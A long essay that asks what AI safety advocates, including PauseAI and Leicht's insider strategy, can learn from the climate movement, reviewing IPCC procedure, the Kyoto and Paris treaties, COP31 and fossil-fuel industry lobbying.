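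PauseAI has less to say about the charge of manufactured support. Its best evidence is that it spent under $600,000 in its first three years and relied on volunteers. The same essay asks AI safety funders for $1 million to $3.5 million a year, which would make the charge easier to bring. Larger sums have since entered politics directly. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes AI safety campaign funds as a major force in the US midterm elections. Opponents can now point to that money even if there are no protests.

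Guilt by association is already a problem. Readers of the essay warned that the public would not distinguish PauseAI from PauseAI US, and one refused to donate to either because of the American group's attacks on other safety advocates. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail in an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to *AI populism's warning shots*, the 20-year-old attacker had joined a PauseAI chat server. PauseAI bans violence and promises to disown anyone who advocates it, but the news site Acutus soon used the attack to accuse safety advocates of extremism. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* cites an exposé that names OpenAI as the site's likely backer. If that is right, a peaceful movement can suffer the damage Leicht predicts partly because its opponents fund efforts to discredit it.

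### Leicht's argument in 2026

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht extends his argument from movements to public attention in general. Once voters care strongly about an AI issue, he argues, policy depends little on its merits and mostly on the state of the economy and the popularity of the politicians who adopt it. His example is the proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction, which he considers an ineffective version of a bad idea. He thinks public anger works well for blocking a law, because opponents need only agree on what they dislike. For policies that need precision, such as safety rules and treaties, he wants negotiators to settle as much as they can before the public takes an interest. He admits that he is deeply troubled by the objection that this is undemocratic.

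*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply by an advocate of a global pause, argues that an anti-AI movement is coming regardless, so safety advocates should join and steer it. Leicht agreed in a comment that the movement will come but doubted that safety advocates could steer it. He thought they might be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to insist that it be international, because an international pause would be harder and slower to achieve and most of their allies would not need one. The result would be a pause in one country. The reply's author expects the US security establishment to block that and press for an international agreement. Leicht thought this relied heavily on officials whom the advocates do not control.

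Later events also tested the insider approach. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, an idea similar to the coordinated slowdown that Leicht had told Schneider might work. Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the effort still lacked a common standard for a slower pace, a way to check compliance, and a government willing to permit and enforce the agreement. President Trump was not interested, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. Experts and companies had thus come close to agreement without a mass movement, but were stuck without the political will that da Rui and Fournes hope to supply. This weakens Leicht's case for relying on insiders, though it does not show that a movement would obtain a well-designed slowdown.

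### When a precedent is a good guide

In a forum debate, Joseph Miller defended PauseAI against the objection that environmentalism may have done more harm than good. He cited the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement in reply, and called this exchange of examples "reference class tennis". Either side can always find another example, because every new problem resembles several old ones.

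A past case supports a prediction about a new one only if they share the features that caused the outcome. Dahlgren notes in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that both fields have prophets of doom, a feared point of no return and companies that put profit first. These similarities support a forecast about AI safety only if they helped produce the climate movement's record. Likewise, a difference between the two problems weakens the comparison only if it involves a cause of that record.

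The case against using climate as a precedent then runs:

1. Climate campaigners could measure the problem, point to a scientific consensus and eventually offer cheap substitutes for fossil fuels, and their late victories still reduced the harm.
2. These advantages caused much of their success, and AI safety advocates may have none of them.
3. Climate campaigners failed for years partly because emitters were numerous and the industry denied the danger. AI has few leading developers, and many of them admit the danger.

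Therefore similar work on AI safety will not necessarily succeed where the climate movement succeeded or fail where it failed.

Most of the differences come from Newman's 2023 list and from *Notes from the other existential risk*, the climate communicator's 2026 essay. Both writers think lessons carry over despite these differences.

### Which way the differences cut

*Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of AI companies and one or two dozen states that matter. The smaller number should make AI easier to govern, but by less than the contrast suggests. China, the United States and the European Union together produce about half of all fossil carbon dioxide, so an agreement among the three could have covered about half of those emissions long ago. The number of emitters therefore cannot explain the whole delay. Governments also feared the cost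 of acting and the advantage rivals would gain, and both fears apply to AI. When the American companies proposed to slow down, China's foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering". That may not be China's final answer, since Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found scepticism in Chinese technology and policy circles but not outright rejection.

Having few developers also makes each one more important. Emissions cuts still reduce warming if one country refuses to make them, but Leicht warns that almost as much risk remains if one leading AI company refuses to slow down. The number of developers may also grow, and *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that this makes it less feasible to control which systems people build.

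The climate movement can measure its problem better than AI safety can, though the gap has narrowed since Newman wrote, because the research group METR now tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, timed by how long they take a skilled person. The historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026, and finds the curve scarier than the carbon dioxide graph that Al Gore made famous. But the curve measures only capability. No one can convert task length into a chance of catastrophe the way climate scientists can convert tonnes of carbon dioxide into degrees of warming, with a stated margin of error. Even among worried experts, the estimates Dahlgren collects range from 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent, with the highest based on the assumption that AI stays unregulated.

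This gap affects campaigning as well as policy. One contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* thinks it is too early to copy climate protests without a scientific consensus, and compares doing so to staging an Extinction Rebellion blockade in the mid-nineteenth century. The comparison is exaggerated, since many leading AI researchers have signed warnings and nobody in 1850 had warned of global warming. But a passer-by who doubts an AI protester will find experts on both sides, rather than a shared body of measurements like the one for climate change.

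Clean substitutes pass the test as a cause, so this difference seriously weakens the comparison. If safe AI never gains the kind of price advantage that made solar panels spread, as Newman suspects, the climate movement's most impressive success gives little reason to expect a similar one in AI, even if advocates prepare patiently.

The usual reply is that safety may cost little in absolute terms, as Newman expects. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who believes that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would remove most of the problem. But Newman's estimate leaves out the opportunities a company loses by not rushing ahead. In a race, those opportunities are the main loss, and a company that gives them up doesn't save money in return, as a household does with solar panels. Customers prefer models that follow instructions, so some safety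 work pays for itself, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would affect everyone.

Restraint also means giving up benefits. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI's builders are pursuing benefits on that scale. This understates what fossil fuels provided, which included cheap heat, transport and fertiliser. But climate campaigners could promise most of those benefits from another source, while someone who wants to halt AI development cannot promise the discoveries that a more capable model might have made. This difference makes the case for AI safety harder to argue, though perhaps less so with voters than with governments and investors. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects few people to credit AI for benefits such as slightly higher growth or new medicines, while everyone will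 notice a round of layoffs.

The evidence for the candour that Newman saw in the AI industry has grown since 2023. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to control the pace of automated AI development, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) counts the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI among those who committed to slowing down. Advocates therefore need to spend less effort proving that a danger exists. But candour does not guarantee support for regulation. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that raised more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Even companies that sincerely want to slow down together may need the government's permission, because American competition law could forbid the agreement.

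The remaining difference is that climate has a soft deadline, while AI that could escape human control would set a hard one. Nobody knows at what level of capability that would happen, so governments cannot write the threshold into a treaty as they did with 1.5°C. If the harm came all at once, campaigners would also have nothing like the floods and heatwaves that gradually made climate change real to voters. Leicht told Schneider that he sees few ways for catastrophic AI risk to produce a series of growing but survivable warnings. Without such warnings, it is harder to win the case for early action, even though the stakes make that case stronger.

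### Five lessons from a climate professional

*Notes from the other existential risk* draws its lessons from the climate movement's mistakes, two of which concern how a movement prepares. Campaigners led people to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, so when 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that they had not lost. The writer advises AI safety advocates to argue less about when human-level AI will arrive and more about which preparations would help in any case. That advice holds even if AI does have a cliff edge, because nobody knows where it is. Climate campaigners also treated adaptation as surrender. Gore called it "a kind of laziness" in 1992 and had changed his mind only by 2008. For AI, adaptation means making society better able to absorb harm, which helps with fraud and cyberattacks but offers little against a loss of control.

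The lesson about China is less well supported. Many campaigners saw China as a wrecker after the Copenhagen summit, but it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. The writer infers that AI advocates should not give up on China. The advice is reasonable, but China had a commercial motive to build panels, and a country that shows restraint in AI gains no comparable export industry.

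The essay also criticizes the movement for relying on facts and fear when arguments from daily life worked better. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 per cent of people worried about losing jobs to AI and 27 per cent, the lowest figure for any concern, worried about AI turning against its makers. Advocates who argue from daily life will recruit more people, but they will also face the problem of capture that Leicht describes.

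Finally, the writer thinks climate campaigners expected too much from crises. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the floods in Pakistan in 2022 produced change in proportion to the problem. The writer agrees with the social philosopher Roman Krznaric that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready for use, all at once, and thinks AI has the crises and ideas but lacks the movement.

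Claude Mythos is a partial counterexample. The Trump administration had promised to leave AI alone, but it intervened forcefully, without pressure from a mass movement, because the model's hacking abilities frightened senior officials and banks. Leicht, who described the episode to Schneider, thinks the resulting policy fits hacking far better than other dangers. Early access to a model gives defenders time to fix their software, but it would not give anyone time to stockpile vaccines against every pathogen a later model might help design.

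## What scientific consensus, Kyoto and Paris changed, and how late

The argument for patience depends on slow preparation having eventually paid off, and diplomacy was the slowest part of that preparation. Since 1988 governments have set up a permanent scientific panel, adopted three climate treaties and held 31 summits. Yearly fossil emissions rose by about three quarters over the same period. They might have risen further without the treaties, so the treaties should be judged against an estimate of what emissions would have been without them. Several groups of economists have tried to make that estimate for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.

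### How the IPCC agrees a text

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its volunteer authors completed full assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Each contains one report on the physical science, one on impacts and one on ways to cut emissions, followed by a synthesis. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that the latest had 782 authors, who drew on 66,000 papers and received almost 200,000 review comments.

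Governments take part in preparing IPCC reports from the start. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments then approve it along with a schedule and a budget, as the panel's *Preparing Reports* describes. Governments also nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientists choose among the nominees. Outside experts review the first draft. Experts and governments then review the second draft at the same time, along with a first draft of the short *Summary for Policymakers*. Governments comment on the summary once more before the final meeting.

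That meeting usually lasts a week. The full chapters need only "acceptance", which the IPCC (2024) defines as agreement that they present a comprehensive and balanced view. The summary needs "approval", so delegates go through it line by line with the authors in the room. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes how objections are handled. The authors suggest new wording. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they discuss it in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many are, the chair sets up a contact group led by one delegate from a rich country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If no wording satisfies everyone, governments can put their disagreement on record or delete the passage. Changing a sentence against the authors' will would expose the panel to severe criticism, so governments can weaken or remove a finding far more easily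 than they can invent one.

In return, a government that has approved a finding can hardly dispute it later in treaty talks. The carbon budget went through this approval process in September 2013. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and critics of one graph complained that it focused only on carbon dioxide and ignored other gases. According to *Changing climate change*, the budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to pass. It was approved more than four years after the two papers in *Nature*, and campaigners could then quote it as something every government had agreed to. Lawyers could also use findings that governments had endorsed. In the Urgenda case, the Dutch courts ordered a 25 per cent cut by 2020, relying on a range from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which the Netherlands had endorsed.

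Approval also lets governments protect their own interests. In 2014 they fought over a paragraph on how effective the Kyoto Protocol had been, because several did not want the paragraph to affect the negotiations for Paris. Frustrated authors suggested that they had produced a summary by policymakers instead of one for them. Approving a summary does not commit a government to act, either. In 2018 the Trump administration approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming but stated for the record that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, at a UN summit, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

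Governments made their first climate promises before the scientific consensus was firm, and many failed to keep them afterwards, which complicates the claim that they were waiting for consensus. When they signed the first climate treaty in 1992, the IPCC still thought natural variability might explain the warming so far. Its 1995 assessment found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol two years later. In 2001 the panel judged human activity "likely" to be the main cause of recent warming, meaning odds of at least 66 per cent, and in 2007 "very likely", meaning at least 90 per cent. Emissions grew faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s.

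### The quarrel over the Seventh Assessment

The panel started its Seventh Assessment in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when to publish the three main reports. One side wants all of them out in 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", a check on collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa reports that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of finishing the reports on impacts and emission cuts afterwards. They argue that developing countries need more time to review the drafts. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) adds that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, so the faster timetable would give them less than three years.

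The complaint about workload is reasonable, since a small delegation has to review thousands of pages. But Russia and Saudi Arabia also sell oil and gas, and would benefit if the stocktake went ahead without a new report on how to cut emissions. An expert consulted for an earlier Carbon Brief *Q&A* (Keating, 2026) expects opponents to use a missed stocktake to weaken the Paris Agreement.

By October, the options for the last of the three reports ranged from September 2028 to July 2029. Governments had argued over this ten-month difference since January 2024, through six meetings. Even the fastest timetable would only partly serve its purpose, because the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028 and only the physical science report would appear before then under every option.

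Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on a timetable by the end of 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), on 4 December 2026 they agreed on a 2027 budget, which kept the panel running, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told *Le Figaro* that the panel could continue its work, but "under very difficult conditions".

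Because countries must reach consensus on each climate assessment, nobody can dismiss the result as the view of one bloc, but a handful of countries can delay it. The process is slow even without a dispute, and the last two assessments took about six and a half years each (Climate Analytics, 2025).

### From Toronto to Kyoto

The Toronto conference of 1988 called for a 20 per cent cut in emissions by 2005, but nobody there could commit a government to it. In 1992, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. They promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but did not specify the level. Rich countries accepted a voluntary aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. American emissions had risen by about 14 per cent by then.

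The convention did create the machinery for later agreements. Countries began to count and report their emissions in a common format, and their ministers met every year. But they never agreed on voting rules, so they still decide by consensus.

In 1995 the parties decided that the next treaty would set binding targets only for rich countries, because those countries had caused most of the problem and could best afford to act. The US Senate objected in July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, sponsored a resolution against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without also setting targets for developing countries in the same period. It passed by 95 votes to 0. Industry had lobbied hard against a treaty, but the vote also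 reflected many senators' sincere fear of losing jobs to China. The resolution had no legal force, but it showed American negotiators that the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, would reject the one they were about to agree to. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 and never asked the Senate to ratify it.

Kyoto gave each rich country an allowance for the five years from 2008 to 2012:

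*Allowance = 5 × emissions in 1990 × (1 − required cut)*

Kyoto's targets differed by country and averaged a cut of 5.2 per cent. A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted an 8 per cent cut received 460 million units for the five-year period, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. At the end of the period, it had to hold a unit for every tonne it had emitted. If it ran short, it could buy units from a country with some to spare, or earn credits by paying for emission cuts abroad, including in developing countries. If it still fell short, it would have to make up the difference in the next period, with a 30 per cent penalty, but it could escape by declining to join that period or by leaving the treaty. Canada was far above its target when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and it paid nothing. Schwab's proposal to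 make leaving an AI treaty expensive addresses this weakness.

The rules for bringing the protocol into force added years of delay. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, and the rich countries among them had to account for at least 55 per cent of rich countries' 1990 emissions. The United States produced 36 per cent of those emissions. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could reach 55 per cent only with Russia, which produced 17 per cent and took until November 2004 to ratify. Kyoto entered into force in February 2005, the year the world was supposed to meet the Toronto target. Its limits first applied in 2008, twenty years after Hansen's testimony.

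### From Copenhagen to Paris

By then China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter, and neither country had a binding target under Kyoto. Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to negotiate a successor that would cover both. On the last night, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord among themselves, under which each country would set its own target. A few governments objected to how the five had drafted it, so the conference, which needed consensus to adopt the accord, could only "take note" of it.

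Kyoto continued with fewer participants. Its second period, from 2013 to 2020, aimed at an 18 per cent cut in emissions, but Japan and Russia took no new targets. The amendment that created this period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 wrote pledge and review, the method improvised at Copenhagen, into a treaty. Every country sets its own target, reports on it and submits a new one every five years, which should be more ambitious than the last. A country breaks the agreement if it fails to submit a plan or a report, but not if it misses its target. The collective goal is to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement doesn't divide that goal among countries, so nothing ensures that the national targets add up to it. Governments rely on publicity and a stocktake every five years to make weak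 pledges embarrassing.

This design met both objections that had stopped Kyoto from growing. China and India would accept targets if they chose the numbers themselves. And because the agreement did not legally require the United States to meet its target, President Obama could join without the Senate. On the last afternoon, American lawyers found that the final text said rich countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts, where they had expected "should". Obama could not have joined without the Senate if "shall" had stayed, and the hosts corrected it as a typing error. Paris entered into force within eleven months, compared with more than seven years for Kyoto.

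Because a president can join the Paris Agreement without the Senate, a later president can leave it the same way. Fournes sees the same weakness in executive bans on AI models. President Trump took the United States out in 2020, President Biden took it back in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the government to leave the 1992 convention and the IPCC. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin it without a new Senate vote.

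### Whether Kyoto cut emissions

Countries complied with Kyoto, but this is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it sounds. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) checked the final accounts of the 36 countries that took part fully. Nine had emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the excess with units or credits. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their commitment allowed.

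Most of that surplus had nothing to do with climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes to "hot air", the spare allowances of former communist countries whose industries collapsed after 1990, the base year for their allowances. Lenient rules for counting forests and land use added another 0.4 billion. The group would still have complied if only one of these sources had been removed, but together they slightly exceed the whole surplus. If the United States and Canada had stayed in, the surplus would have been a further billion tonnes smaller.

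Economists estimate the treaty's own effect by comparing each country's emissions with what they would likely have been without it, but their estimates differ.

| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect of Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | 40 countries, 1995–2007 | Domestic emissions 7 per cent lower, carbon footprint unchanged |
| Maamoun | 153 countries, 1995–2012 | About 7 per cent lower |
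| Nguyen and colleagues | 197 countries, 1990–2020 | About 9 per cent lower |
| Almer and Winkler | 15 Western countries, each against a synthetic twin | No lasting significant effect |

*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) compares how average emissions changed between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007 in countries with and without Kyoto targets. Governments that ratify a climate treaty may be greener anyway, which would exaggerate its effect. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept a target, assuming that membership does not itself affect emissions. They estimate that Kyoto cut emissions inside the committed countries by 7 per cent.

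They then calculated each country's carbon footprint by adding the emissions that went into its imports and subtracting those that went into its exports. The footprints did not shrink. Imported emissions rose by about 17 percentage points as a share of domestic ones, so the emissions cut at home had apparently moved abroad, an effect economists call leakage. Their companion paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), found that the treaty led committed countries to import about 8 per cent more carbon from uncommitted ones.

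China's entry into the World Trade Organization could also explain the leakage result. Most countries ratified Kyoto in 2002, China's first year as a member, and Western countries would have bought more Chinese goods in those years with or without a climate treaty. The use of court membership is also questionable, because China, India and the United States stayed outside both the court and Kyoto's targets. Membership therefore partly separates slow-growing European economies from fast-growing Asian ones. The data also end in 2007, a year before the limits applied, so they cover only what governments did in anticipation.

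Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, think such estimates are spurious. Emissions in rich countries were already flat before 1997 while those elsewhere were climbing, so a simple comparison will find a gap after Kyoto even if the treaty did nothing. They built a synthetic twin for each country, a weighted average of places without targets, with the weights chosen so that the twin's emissions matched the country's before the treaty. The effect in any later year is then:

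*Effect = the country's actual emissions − the twin's emissions*

When they built the twins from American states, which resemble Western countries more closely than developing countries do, they found no significant and lasting effect for any of the 15 countries. The result was the same whether they dated the treaty from its adoption, ratification or entry into force. The method can detect a large shock, since it picked up the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland. *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, the published version, concludes slightly more softly that there is "very little evidence" of a reduction.

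In *The Kyoto protocol*, Maamoun (2019) used a related method but found the opposite, an emissions cut of about 7 per cent. Maamoun explained in an interview for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* that earlier work had judged countries one by one, while Kyoto was a collective agreement whose effect appears when they are taken as a group. This makes statistical sense, because a 7 per cent change in one country is easily lost among the effects of mild winters and recessions, and averaging over dozens of countries removes much of that noise. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the countries share, though, so the result still depends on how well the comparison countries match them.

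The newest estimate adds little. *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) finds that emissions fell by about 9 per cent after countries ratified Kyoto, with no clear effect from its second period. The paper handles the different ratification dates better than earlier studies did. But it counts every country that ratified, including China and others that had no target, so the 9 per cent figure does not isolate the effect of binding limits.

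Together, the studies support a cut in emissions of between zero and 7 per cent in the countries with targets. Those countries produced about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide by 2010. Even a 7 per cent cut would have avoided only about 3 billion tonnes over the five years, less than the world now emits in a month, and leakage would reduce that further.

All of these methods miss any influence Kyoto had on all countries at once. Almer and Winkler acknowledge that measuring it would require an identical Earth without the treaty. Kyoto's defenders see much of its value in this wider influence, through the carbon accounting it established, the carbon market the European Union built to meet its target, and the mistakes it helped Paris avoid. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has quantified them.

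### How much of the fall in projected warming belongs to Paris

Diplomats make a much larger claim for the Paris Agreement. The *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a UNFCCC draft decision for November's COP31 summit, declared that the agreement "is working". It said that expected warming had fallen from more than 4°C in some projections before 2015 to about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans in full.

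The 2.6°C matches the latest estimate from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), as reported in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). But the draft compares this figure, which assumes countries keep their current promises, with 4°C, which comes from projections with little or no new climate policy. Under current policies, UNEP's estimate is 2.8°C, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints part of the report. Estimates in 2015 that counted policies already in force were nearer 3.6°C. When both projections are based on existing policies, the fall is about 0.8°C instead of 1.4°C, which still avoids a great deal of harm.

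| Estimate of warming by 2100 | Current policies | Pledges for 2030 and 2035, in full |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

Small changes from one row to the next mean little. In *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025 to changes in its method and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. It concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle".

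Paris's share of the longer fall is hard to isolate because so much else changed after 2015. Solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, mainly because they became cheap, and fossil fuel use grew more slowly than analysts had predicted. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but it is unclear whether countries would have passed the same laws without a treaty. Almost every country joined Paris, so there are too few countries outside it for economists to estimate what members would have emitted without it.

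The Paris Agreement's expectation that pledges will rise every five years can be checked directly, and the record is poor. Climate Action Tracker finds that global progress has stalled for five years, and that the latest pledges, for 2035, did not improve its warming projection. To limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. UNEP expects the new pledges to deliver a cut of 11 to 15 per cent if countries meet them in full.

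Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming falls from 2.6°C to 2.1°C when it adds binding long-term targets to the nearer ones, though most of these long-term targets fall due long after the politicians who set them have left office. Some of the targets trace back to the Paris Agreement. In Britain, ministers asked their official advisers in 2018 what the agreement's goals required, and Parliament adopted a target of net zero by 2050 the following year.

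More cases like Britain's would be good evidence that the treaties mattered, especially in countries where cheap solar power or a change of government does not explain the new law equally well. Evidence for Kyoto's effect would be that countries with demanding targets cut emissions more than similar countries with easy ones, that the difference appeared only after the treaty, and that carbon footprints fell along with domestic emissions. If Paris works, its stocktakes should lead to stronger pledges and then stronger policies. The American exit is a poor test of the agreement's effect on American emissions, because the same president also favours coal and oil, but it is a better test of the effect on other countries. If membership restrains governments, they should relax their own plans as the largest economy leaves. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted new plans, so the procedure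 has survived so far, though the plans are weak.

### COP31 in Antalya

The summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, after the longest talks in the history of the UN climate process. Turkey and Australia, which presided jointly, had proposed an "Antalya pact" to sum up what governments had agreed. The European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. The text contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports.

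Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries, and rely largely on unnamed sources. By their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a "transition away from fossil fuels", and claimed the support of 130 countries, while groups with more than 100 members opposed the demand. Many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its gaps. Both accounts can be true, since the EU preferred having no pact to having one that left out fossil fuels, and either side could block the other under consensus rules.

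Governments adopted limited decisions on help for workers who lose their jobs in the energy transition and for countries struck by climate disasters. They could not agree on the two items closest to the treaty's purpose, the work programme for cutting emissions and guidance for national pledges, so both go on next year's agenda.

Outside the formal negotiations, no country has a veto, and countries moved faster. A growing group of them is promoting "roadmaps" for moving away from fossil fuels, and around 80 signed up to a global target of 35 per cent of final energy from electricity by 2035, up from about a fifth today. These commitments are voluntary, so they leave out the producers with the most to lose. They also risk repeating Kyoto's leakage if factories move to countries that have not joined. The EU has begun to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and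 cement, which removes some of the incentive to move. In Antalya, many developing countries attacked that charge as a unilateral trade measure.

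## How much of the delay the fossil-fuel industry caused

Negotiators designed both Kyoto and Paris around the US Senate, and many campaigners blame oil and coal companies for the Senate's resistance. If the campaigners are right, AI safety advocates should expect the AI industry to be their main obstacle. If governments would have delayed anyway, defeating the AI industry's lobbyists would help less than advocates hope.

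### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Exxon's scientists began warning managers in the late 1970s that burning fossil fuels would heat the planet. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 journal papers. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 temperature forecasts along with the carbon dioxide levels behind them. Exxon's own scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from other researchers.

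Supran and colleagues compared each forecast with the temperatures measured up to 2019, in two ways. The simpler test compares warming per decade. The other allows for wrong guesses about future emissions, by relating warming to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trapped:

*Implied response = heat trapped by a doubling of carbon dioxide × temperature change ÷ change in heat trapped*

A scientist who understood the physics but misjudged how much coal the world would burn could fail the first test and pass the second. A forecast passed if it differed from the measurements by no more than the 95 per cent margin of error. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed the first test and 12 passed the second. When each graph or table was counted once, however many scenarios it showed, 10 of 12 passed the first and nine passed the second. The share that passed therefore ranged from 63 to 83 per cent, depending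 on the test and how forecasts were counted. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as academic and government scientists predicted.

Vague forecasts pass such tests more easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score. A score of 100 per cent is a perfect match, and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's models averaged 72 to 75 per cent. Hansen's 1988 forecasts scored between 38 and 66 per cent on the simpler test. Yet in 2000 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

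Two of the three authors have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, but Exxon's forecasts are public and anyone can repeat the comparison. It is strong evidence that Exxon misled people but weaker evidence that it caused delay, because Exxon knew about as much as government scientists did and had published five of the 12 documents in the scientific literature. The National Academy of Sciences had told officials in 1979 that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, so they did not need Exxon's files to learn this.

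### Doubt, cost and procedure

The Global Climate Coalition led the American industry's early campaign. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs its history from tax records, testimony, archives and interviews. The National Association of Manufacturers founded the coalition in June 1989, a year after Hansen's testimony. It started with 16 member organisations and had 79 two years later. On average, oil and gas organisations made up only about 15 per cent of its members, while electric utilities and coal, steel and rail companies made up about 45 per cent. Its recorded spending from 1994 to 2001 was $8.3 million, a small sum for industries of that size, though members also lobbied separately.

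Casting doubt on the science gives politicians who would rather not act a respectable reason to wait. Supran's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee quotes an Exxon strategy from 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The coalition also cast doubt on the science, holding a press conference the day before the IPCC was due to present its 1992 assessment, with two well-known critics of climate science who said there was essentially no evidence of global warming.

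In December 1995 the coalition's scientists told it in a memo that nearly all the critics' arguments were false. It still joined an attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the IPCC's finding of a "discernible human influence". Critics accused him of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The attack did not sway diplomats, and in July 1996 the parties to the climate convention endorsed the assessment. BP left the coalition that October.

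After governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main US trade association, turned to influencing public opinion. In April 1998 an API employee circulated a draft *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), which staff from Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several conservative groups had helped to write. They would count it as victory when average citizens and the media recognised "uncertainties in climate science". They proposed to recruit and train five scientists new to the debate, brief reporters, supply materials to schools, and spend $5 million over at least two years on a data centre as an alternative to the IPCC.

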